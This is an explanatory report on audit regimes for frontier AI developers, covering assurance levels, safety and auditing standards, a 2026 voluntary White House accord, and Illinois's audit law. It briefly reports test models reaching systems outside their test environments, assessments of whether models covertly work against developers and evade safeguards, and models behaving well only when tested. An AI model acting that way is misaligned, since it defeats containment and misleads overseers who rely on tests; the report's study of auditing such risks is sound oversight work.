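# Audit regimes for frontier AI developers: compliance checks, readiness reviews and binding standards

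## What an audit is, and what it can be checked against

An audit regime for frontier AI developers is the set of rules under which outsiders check the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The rules cover who may audit, what the auditor compares the company with, how much the auditor can see, and what happens after a bad finding. Governments, companies and researchers are drafting such rules before anyone has settled what counts as adequate safety at these companies. An auditor needs something to check against, so much of the argument over AI audits is about what that should be.

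Most audit vocabulary comes from accountants and product-safety engineers. People in AI tend to use the same words more loosely.

### Evaluation, inspection, audit and certification

*Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary maintained by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a specified procedure, such as measuring the pressure at which a pipe bursts. In AI, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves is usually called an evaluation. An evaluation might test, for instance, whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Somebody still has to decide whether the result is good enough, so *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,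 treats testing and that decision as separate steps.

An inspector examines the thing itself and decides whether it meets requirements. If the requirements are general, the inspector may rely on professional judgement. The finding usually holds only for the items the inspector looked at, or for the batch they came from.

An auditor gathers records, statements and other information about a product, a process or a whole organization, and determines how far it meets requirements set in advance. ISO and IEC say the requirements must be set first because an auditor who does not know them cannot know what information to collect. For AI developers, a workable definition of an audit is a systematic check against stated criteria, done by someone independent of the work and ending in a reported conclusion. An evaluation can supply part of the evidence, along with interviews, meeting minutes and release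 records.

Certification is a statement by an independent body, made after the checking, that the requirements are met. When the company makes that statement about itself, ISO and IEC call it a declaration. They use "accreditation" for an outside body's statement that a certifier is competent. None of these statements is a legal guarantee on its own.

An internal auditor works for the company. This includes an outside consultant who performs internal audits on the company's behalf and under its control. An external auditor is free of the company's control. ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another party's authority, from impartiality, which is freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. An auditor can be independent without being impartial, for example when the audited company pays the fee.

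The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), whose substance dates from 2007, requires internal auditors who invoke it to disclose prominently that they are not independent. They may not use the word "independent" in the report's title, and they must restrict who uses the report.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion justifies. Accountants recognize two levels and word their conclusions differently for each. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international standards for auditors, compares them in its *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025). With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the information is, in all material respects, prepared in line with the criteria. With limited assurance, the auditor reports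 only that nothing has come to light to suggest otherwise.

Suppose a developer states that it tested every model it released last year for dangerous cyber skills. An auditor who reports "we found no reason to think the statement wrong" may have done much less work than one who reports "in our opinion the statement is correct", though the two sound alike to a casual reader.

Neither reasonable nor limited assurance means certainty. Even under reasonable assurance, auditors examine samples, and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Limited assurance ranges from just above the point where a reader's confidence rises by more than a trivial amount to just below reasonable assurance, and no minimum list of procedures applies. A reader therefore learns little from the label alone, although auditors who find a sign of trouble must investigate until they can resolve it. Auditors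 may also mix levels within one engagement. An AI auditor could give reasonable assurance that certain tests took place and limited assurance about the security of the company's servers, if the report makes clear which level applies to each.

An audit of financial statements carries reasonable assurance and a "review" carries limited assurance, according to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). ISSA 5000 concerns sustainability reports, in which companies describe matters such as emissions and labour practices. Checking these reports is more like AI safety auditing than auditing a balance sheet is, because much of the material is descriptive and many of the measurements are new. Most jurisdictions that are making assurance of sustainability reports mandatory have begun with limited assurance and plan to require reasonable assurance later. For frontier AI, *Frontier AI Auditing*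 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-step scale called the AI Assurance Levels.

Under the accountants' rules, an auditor's conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined, and the auditor offers no view on whether the process will keep working. This restriction matters a great deal for AI because a developer may change its models, filters and tools within weeks of the auditor's last visit.

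### Safety standards and auditing standards

In this debate, "standard" can mean either a safety standard or an auditing standard. A safety standard is a rule for what a developer must do or achieve, and auditors check the developer against it. An auditing standard is a rule for how auditors must work. It covers what evidence they need, how independent and competent they must be, and how they report. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction and adds that neither kind necessarily implies regulation.

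ISSA 5000 is a clear example of an auditing standard. It binds auditors to a code of ethics and to quality controls within their firms, and they can use it with any suitable set of reporting criteria. It does not limit a company's emissions or specify what the company must disclose. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for auditing company accounts, inspects audit firms and disciplines auditors.

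Safety standards can be performance standards or design standards, a distinction Carnahan and Phelps illustrate with a water pipe. A performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, even if a manufacturer could make a better pipe from stainless steel. They prefer performance standards where possible because they leave room for invention. Performance standards have an obvious appeal for AI, but they depend on a trustworthy test.

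An audit can lack either kind of standard. Without a safety standard, the auditor has a sound method but little to apply it to. The accountants' framework does not let auditors use their own expectations and experience as criteria. Criteria must be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that similarly qualified auditors would reach reasonably consistent results. Auditors can check the company's own claims instead, but this is useful only if the claims are substantive. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that says only that it thought about safety before deploying a system. An auditor could verify that claim to the highest level of assurance without making anyone safer. An incomplete standard causes a similar problem. Carnahan and Phelps point out that if buyers want to know whether a coffee pot is electrically safe, a standard for the cord alone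 will not help them, because the heating element can hurt them too.

Without an auditing standard, findings are not comparable, even if the rule is clear. One auditor might read the company's summary of its tests while another reruns them, and both could report compliance. Frontier AI has been close to this situation. Brundage and colleagues describe outside assessors who get non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, on terms the public rarely sees, with developers able to influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

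### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of benchmarks. Laws define frontier developers by training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and by revenue, which are easier to establish in a dispute.

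The closest things to safety standards for frontier AI developers are mostly documents the developers wrote themselves. A safety framework is a published document that explains how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The first appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. The research nonprofit METR compared all twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

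The typical framework works as a chain of if-then commitments. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon. It promises to test for that capability. If a model has it, or comes close, the developer promises stronger protections before going further, and in many frameworks it promises to stop if the protections are not ready. METR counted nine recurring elements:

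| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new protections | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the trained model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and misuse once the model is in use | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When the company will hold a model back | 9 |
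| Halting development | When it will stop building one | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | When and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and outside oversight of the framework | 12 |
| Updates | How the company will revise the document | 12 |

The rarest element, full elicitation, bears directly on whether a reassuring test result means anything.

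Developers' safety frameworks are uneven as audit criteria. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. They found the frameworks more specific about frontier AI and quicker to change. But the companies often did not state what they meant by risk, why they chose a particular threshold, or how a given test result translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. The international standards handle those questions better, but in abstract terms, and their drafters did not have frontier AI in mind. Microsoft's framework, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" to a weapons expert, but an auditor would need more than that phrase to decide whether a model provides it.

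Some of these documents now have legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with what the law calls a frontier AI framework.

### One promise, three audits

Alder, a fictional developer, promises in its safety framework to test every new model for cyber capability before release, and to hold back any model that can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. It tests its newest model, the model fails to break in, and Alder releases it. Nobody at the company has noticed that a configuration error cut the model off from half its tools during the test.

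A compliance auditor checks whether Alder did what its written rule requires. The auditor collects the framework, the test logs and the release record, and confirms that the test took place before release and used the same version of the model that customers received. The auditor is right to pass Alder, because Alder made no commitment about how hard its testers would try to draw out the model's abilities. If the framework had included such a commitment, the auditor would have had a reason to look at the tools.

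A readiness reviewer asks whether the team would notice a wrong result and respond to it. The reviewer checks whether anyone reads the transcripts of the failed break-ins or only the score, whether a second person reruns a surprising test, and whether the head of testing can stop a launch two days before it is due. The reviewer might also give the team a deliberately corrupted result and time how long they take to catch it. At Alder, one engineer reads the score, and managers had fixed the launch date before the test began, so the reviewer reports that the company is not ready, even though it broke none of its rules. This finding depends on the reviewer's judgement, and a different reviewer might have been more lenient. Under the accountants' rules, the exercise would not count as assurance unless somebody had first written down what "ready" means.

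A binding standard is a safety standard enforced by law, so Alder no longer chooses the test. A regulator might prescribe a particular test network, require twenty attempts with every tool switched on, set the pass mark at no more than one successful break-in, and fine any company that releases a model that exceeds it. The auditor would check the conditions and the score. The requirement about tools would expose Alder's error, and the fine would give Alder a reason to find it first. American regulators already treat children's products somewhat like this, with mandatory independent testing backed by civil and criminal penalties and a recall system. The weak point is then the standard itself. A network that was hard to enter when officials chose it may be a poor measure of danger two years later, and a model that can't break into it may succeed against a different kind of target.

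### Five positions

People who agree that outsiders should check frontier developers disagree about which of these audits to build first and who should write the rules. Some want developers to accept audits voluntarily, so that auditors can gain experience before legislators fix the details. Others want auditors to check whether a developer keeps the promises in its published framework, which is the approach of Illinois's audit law. Supporters of adequacy and readiness reviews want auditors to judge whether a developer's safeguards and people are good enough for the risks ahead, whatever its written rules require. Others want an industry-funded standards body to write and enforce common rules under government supervision. Still others want public authorities to set the requirements themselves, with the power to fine a developer or block a model that falls short.

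## The case for voluntary audits: the White House Accord of 2026

At the White House on 29 September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a one-page promise to have outsiders check their AI safety controls. President Donald Trump also signed the document, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after his administration's new name for AI. It is the main American example of voluntary auditing. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

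### What the companies promised

The accord has four layers, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. First, each company monitors its own models during training and use, particularly for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not break into other computer systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

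The promise about break-ins responds to real events. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) notes that it sets no consequences for a breach. The signers allowed for later legislation, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", and committed to the steps whether or not that happens.

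The external auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so even a weak filter could pass. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress.

### Dates without criteria

The original text contained no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. It will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on boards is weaker. Each company "will aim to" have its independent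 board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, in the White House's words, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The sequence is awkward. Companies must hire an auditor a month before they must settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. The board committee may also review compliance before the auditor has reported anything because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

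The accord also sets no audit criteria, auditor qualifications or level of assurance. Kumari observes in *US AI accord* that the signers chose no common auditor or testing method. They agreed only to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between developers to slow the pace of AI. Auditors' reports go to the board committee, and companies don't have to publish them.

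### The auditors named so far

Anthropic had started before the accord, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Each side expects to commit at least $1 billion to it over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cited the accord and added METR, the nonprofit that compared the developers' safety frameworks, and SecureBio. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

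OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that their work supports its commitments under the accord. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will run two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. Goodfire will analyse and debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which is closer to engineering support than to an audit.

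Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not appear to have named auditors by early December.

### Why start with voluntary audits

Trump argues that the companies have every reason to behave. He told reporters that he saw "tremendous self-policing" and that the executives "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Zuckerberg wrote in a post that it matters that the leaders of every major American lab have committed to several layers of audit and review, and that this should give people more confidence in the technology (reproduced in The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

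Speed is the easiest advantage to show. METR's staff had begun work inside Anthropic 16 days after the signing, and OpenAI had agreements with four assessors after 48 days. Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with similar provisions on risk management, governance and outside evaluation. But the accord was only partly responsible for this speed, because Amodei had already promised embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had matched that pledge on 12 September. The accord's effect on speed will be easier to judge at the four companies that had not acted by December.

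The argument for flexibility is that testing methods are immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about settings other than the ones tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral researcher, adds that results are less accurate for systems of several agents than for single models. A law requiring a specific test in 2026 would have to use one of these methods, and developers might then spend years preparing for a poor test. Under a voluntary scheme, OpenAI can have one group study deception and another study its monitoring, and drop whichever approach proves useless.

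Opponents of early regulation also think that rules make the United States lose ground to China. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, calls unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America". He was commenting on an earlier measure, the June 2026 order that invited developers to submit models for government testing before release. That order expressly ruled out using its testing scheme to create mandatory licensing. On this view, the accord rightly has companies try out audits first, so that everyone can learn which ones work before Congress codifies those, if it needs to. American power companies also went through a voluntary period before 2007.

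Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, covering testing, transparency and related matters, and their record offers some evidence of what such commitments achieve. A year later, MIT Technology Review asked the companies for details. Its article *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) reported better red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and more watermarking of AI-generated content, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the replies, could not tell whether the companies would have taken the same measures without the commitments.

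This record is a problem for the plan to learn first and legislate later, because the plan depends on openness. If assessors' methods and findings stay with board committees, legislators will know little more in 2028 than they do now. Anthropic gave METR the right to publish, which partly addresses this concern, but it did so by choice, and the accord would have allowed a confidential report.

### How the internal layer could work

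Three of the accord's four layers are internal to the company, so the accord depends heavily on how the internal team works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a manual. It predates the accord and draws on practice in banking and other industries, and no frontier developer has yet tested the full design.

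An internal audit function checks a company's controls and reports directly to the board, so that managers who want to launch a product cannot hide a bad finding. Its head, the chief audit executive, proposes an audit plan, usually for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. The auditors are independent of the teams they examine but not of the company. Gomez and colleagues divide the auditors' possible work into three levels.

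| Level | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | What this level misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities and filters on harmful output can be trusted | Quickly | Theft of the model |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response | Moderately | How often attacks on the model succeed |
| Governance | Who can approve or stop a release, and what the board hears | Slowly | Whether technical controls work |

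Governance audits are the cheapest and least disruptive, which could tempt a company with a deadline to do only those. The 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax shows why that is risky. The company had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures, but attackers exploited known software flaws it had left unpatched.

Staffing involves a trade-off between secrecy and credibility. Employees can review sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. A contractor can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows the company less well and may also be selling it consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal chief audit executive who controls the plan and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. A company that has to form a team by 31 December might instead copy Monzo, a British bank that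 began with fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of a developer's model tests would happen about once every three releases. They would keep the annual cycle for governance and stable systems, but auditors could return every three or six months for the highest-risk areas or after a serious incident. When something unexpected happens, a review lasting six to eight weeks could give limited assurance, and automated checks could monitor access logs continuously. More frequent audits would take time away from safety work, since the staff who answer auditors' questions are often the ones who do it.

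The value of an audit depends on what the auditors can access. Policies and organization charts show what a company intends to do, and written procedures show how it plans to do it. Auditors need interviews and incident records to find out whether staff follow the procedures, and they need logs, test results and sometimes the model itself to check the technical controls. Gomez and colleagues say that if a company withholds the technical material, its auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain why. Before refusing access, the company can try isolated rooms, monitored sessions and time limits.

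The accord leaves two weak points in this design. The internal team must both check the controls and ensure that problems get fixed, but people who design a fix should not later audit it. Gomez and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for auditors who come from technical or safety teams. The accord also requires the board committee to be independent without defining independence. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier research that casts doubt on whether internal auditors can stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

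### Who counts as an auditor

Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues that the accord's largest gap is that it does not specify who may do the independent assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that a firm might help design a company's controls and then give them a favourable report, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

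Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so rules of this kind would probably bring it business, and they could shut out research groups that have never sought accreditation. But her point does not depend on her motives. NPR reported much the same problem for evaluators, who without uniform rules face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. Terms already differ between developers. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic without approval, while Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects which employees Apollo's assessors may speak to.

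The developers accept the premise but draw the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. OpenAI gave its critics a similar answer, quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying it would share what it learns to help establish best practices. On this reasoning, the field learns what an auditor needs to know by carrying out early assessments. A qualification rule written today would have to rely on existing credentials, mostly from accounting and cybersecurity, which do not show that someone can tell when a model is behaving well only because it is being tested. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance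 professionals automatically qualify to assess every part of an AI system.

This reply also has a political version. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials had long distrusted the groups best placed to do the work because of their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". If those officials had written the list of approved auditors in September, they might have left out the most experienced ones.

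The reply is convincing on technical skill, which is hard to define while the methods keep changing, but much weaker on independence, where other professions settled the basic rules long ago. Developers could agree now, without two years of experiments, that an assessor should disclose its commercial ties and should not audit controls it helped to build. Anthropic already has a rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic also decides whether that test is met by Accenture, its partner in a programme to which each has pledged at least $1 billion. Payment by the audited company raises a further doubt, and other industries have direct evidence on it.

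## The case for checking developers against their own published rules

Under the White House accord, a company and its auditor decide privately what the auditor will check. A compliance audit limits that freedom by checking the company against its own published safety framework, which anyone can read. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, made a detailed case for starting with compliance audits in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay from June 2026. He was about to join OpenAI at the time, although he offered the proposal as his own. On 6 July, Illinois became the first state to require such an audit by law.

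### Ball's argument

Ball's argument started from a deadlock over model releases. The administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model and seemed to be limiting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, yet no official could say what a developer had to do to win approval. Ball argued that without a standard, officials would refuse every request for a general release. He also thought that a hurried standard would not help much, since one published the next day might be irrelevant by September.

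Ball believes that safety in this field comes from experience. Nobody could have designed modern cybersecurity when software was new, and AI developers likewise learn which safeguards work by releasing models widely and watching what happens. For example, he thought some of Fable's restrictions were too tight, and expected that Anthropic could have made the model more usable without making it less safe if the public had been able to keep using it.

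Ball would start from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which he considers the best first draft of a standard because the companies have the most experience. State laws already require large developers to publish frameworks and review them regularly, so the drafts should improve. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company follows its framework. They also learn little from a static document about a company that uses much of its computing power for automated AI research, in which models help build stronger models. Ball wants auditors to test whether developers follow their frameworks and to examine how they govern that research.

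The auditors would be private organizations licensed by government. Ball doubts that a federal agency could pay enough, buy computing power quickly enough or invent new methods, such as continuous audits run partly by AI. He also expects foreign governments to accept a private body's findings more readily than an American agency's. The auditors would examine each developer as a whole, because developers produce many models, use some of them internally before release, and may one day update a model's weights every hour.

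Finally, Ball sees checking a company against its own rules as a temporary stage. Auditors with strong technical staff, working inside developers and closely with government, would learn which practices work and gradually converge on the best ones. After a few years, either the auditors or a government agency could write proper safety standards, and Ball has no preference between the two.

Much of the argument depends on this last step, and Ball offers little support for it beyond the expectation that experts will learn. The compliance audit of Alder, the fictional developer, never examined the disconnected tools, so nobody would have learned from it how to write a better testing rule. Compliance audits could lead to better standards, but only if auditors are allowed to look beyond the rule and share what they find.

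### What Illinois requires

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The act requires audits only of large frontier developers, which are companies that train such a model and had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

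From 1 January 2028, developers covered by the Act must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework on catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and risks from internal use. The company decides what to say about each subject, so it could set a very high danger threshold and still meet the requirement to cover thresholds.

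The audit duty starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and a ban on misleading statements. The 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so the required audit does not cover them. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

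The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The Illinois Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's large partnership with Anthropic would disqualify it from auditing the company. The Act does not expressly forbid a firm from auditing controls it helped to design, which was one of Desai's worries about the accord. It does require the report to list any conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit.

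The developer must give auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act. To protect trade secrets or security, it may forbid them to take notes, copy documents or remove anything, and may require them to work on its premises. But an auditor without notes will struggle to show later how they reached a conclusion. The clause does not mention interviews or tests on the model, so auditors who want either may have to negotiate for it.

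The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also name the auditors, describe their methods and the information they reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The auditor must go beyond a simple compliance check and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its duties and given them enough authority. The Act does not specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or only limited assurance.

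Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act permits redactions then too, so the officials who enforce the law will ordinarily read a version the company has edited. Another clause exempts any unredacted report in officials' possession from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit.

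The Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer is liable if it skips the audit, breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident or makes a banned statement. An unfavourable audit report triggers no penalty on its own, and officials cannot block a model because of it. But the law firm Cooley warns in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* that a report may show regulators where a company's practice departs from its policy, and may become evidence against it. Companies therefore have reason to prepare carefully for the audit and to prefer a lenient auditor.

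### Do "generally accepted auditing standards" exist for this work?

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean their profession's rules for auditing financial statements, which are of little use for judging a test of a model's cyber skills. The profession's broader rules on assurance are more helpful, but no generally accepted standard yet settles questions such as how many failed attempts show that a model cannot break into a system, or whether the auditor should rerun a test or may trust the developer's logs.

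*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that three technology trade groups called the law's audit premature before the law passed. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress objected that there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or agreed safety standards. The center supports the law and replies that everyone has until 2028 to develop them, and that a legal duty will speed up the work. The center may turn out to be right, but its reply concedes that the methods were missing when the governor signed. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill along with OpenAI, acknowledged a similar gap when it announced its embedded evaluators in September.

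The Act does not direct any official to write an auditing standard, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests only that the emergency management agency could issue non-binding guidance. Without either, developers and auditors will decide in their contracts what the Act's wording on audits means, much as they do now, until the Attorney General challenges an audit and a court has to rule.

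Finding auditors may be difficult too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few qualified auditors will be available in the short term, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law demands. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden advise developers to consider a trial audit before the audit requirement takes effect. Trial audits could also show which methods work, if companies share the results.

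### California and New York

Illinois took most of its other provisions from two earlier laws. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). The three states use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The table draws on the comparison by Latham & Watkins.

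| | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

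Developers in California and New York must still describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. But as Latham & Watkins point out, each developer writes that policy itself. A developer that made little use of third parties could comply by saying so.

New York came close to requiring audits first. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, the bill that reached the State Assembly in March 2025 required a yearly independent audit of compliance, with a redacted report for the Attorney General. Sources disagree about when this requirement was removed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights writes that New York passed an audit requirement, then removed it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) traces the removal to an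 earlier amendment, before the governor's rewrite.

The second account is more convincing because it separates the two stages and identifies what the governor's rewrite changed. The rewrite deleted a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Industry pressure may still explain why the audit clause had already been removed before the rewrite. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to follow their frameworks but provides no auditor to check that they do.

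New York also dropped a less noticed requirement from an earlier State Senate text, which was that developers write their safety rules with enough "detail and specificity" for a third party to readily check compliance. The final law requires a framework that describes the company's approach "in detail". Illinois, the only state that requires an audit, does not require a detailed description.

### Can a company pass by promising little?

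Alder passed its compliance audit because it had promised so little. The main objection to the Illinois approach is that penalizing broken promises gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. How much this matters depends partly on what companies' frameworks already commit them to.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research group SaferAI assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. For each company and criterion, a researcher gave a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, and recorded the supporting quotations and reasons.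 Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. Two more researchers reviewed all 780 scores.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately aspirational benchmark, so a low score partly reflects how young the field is. The scores for audit commitments are more uneven:

| Company | Overall | Internal audit | External audit |
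|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |

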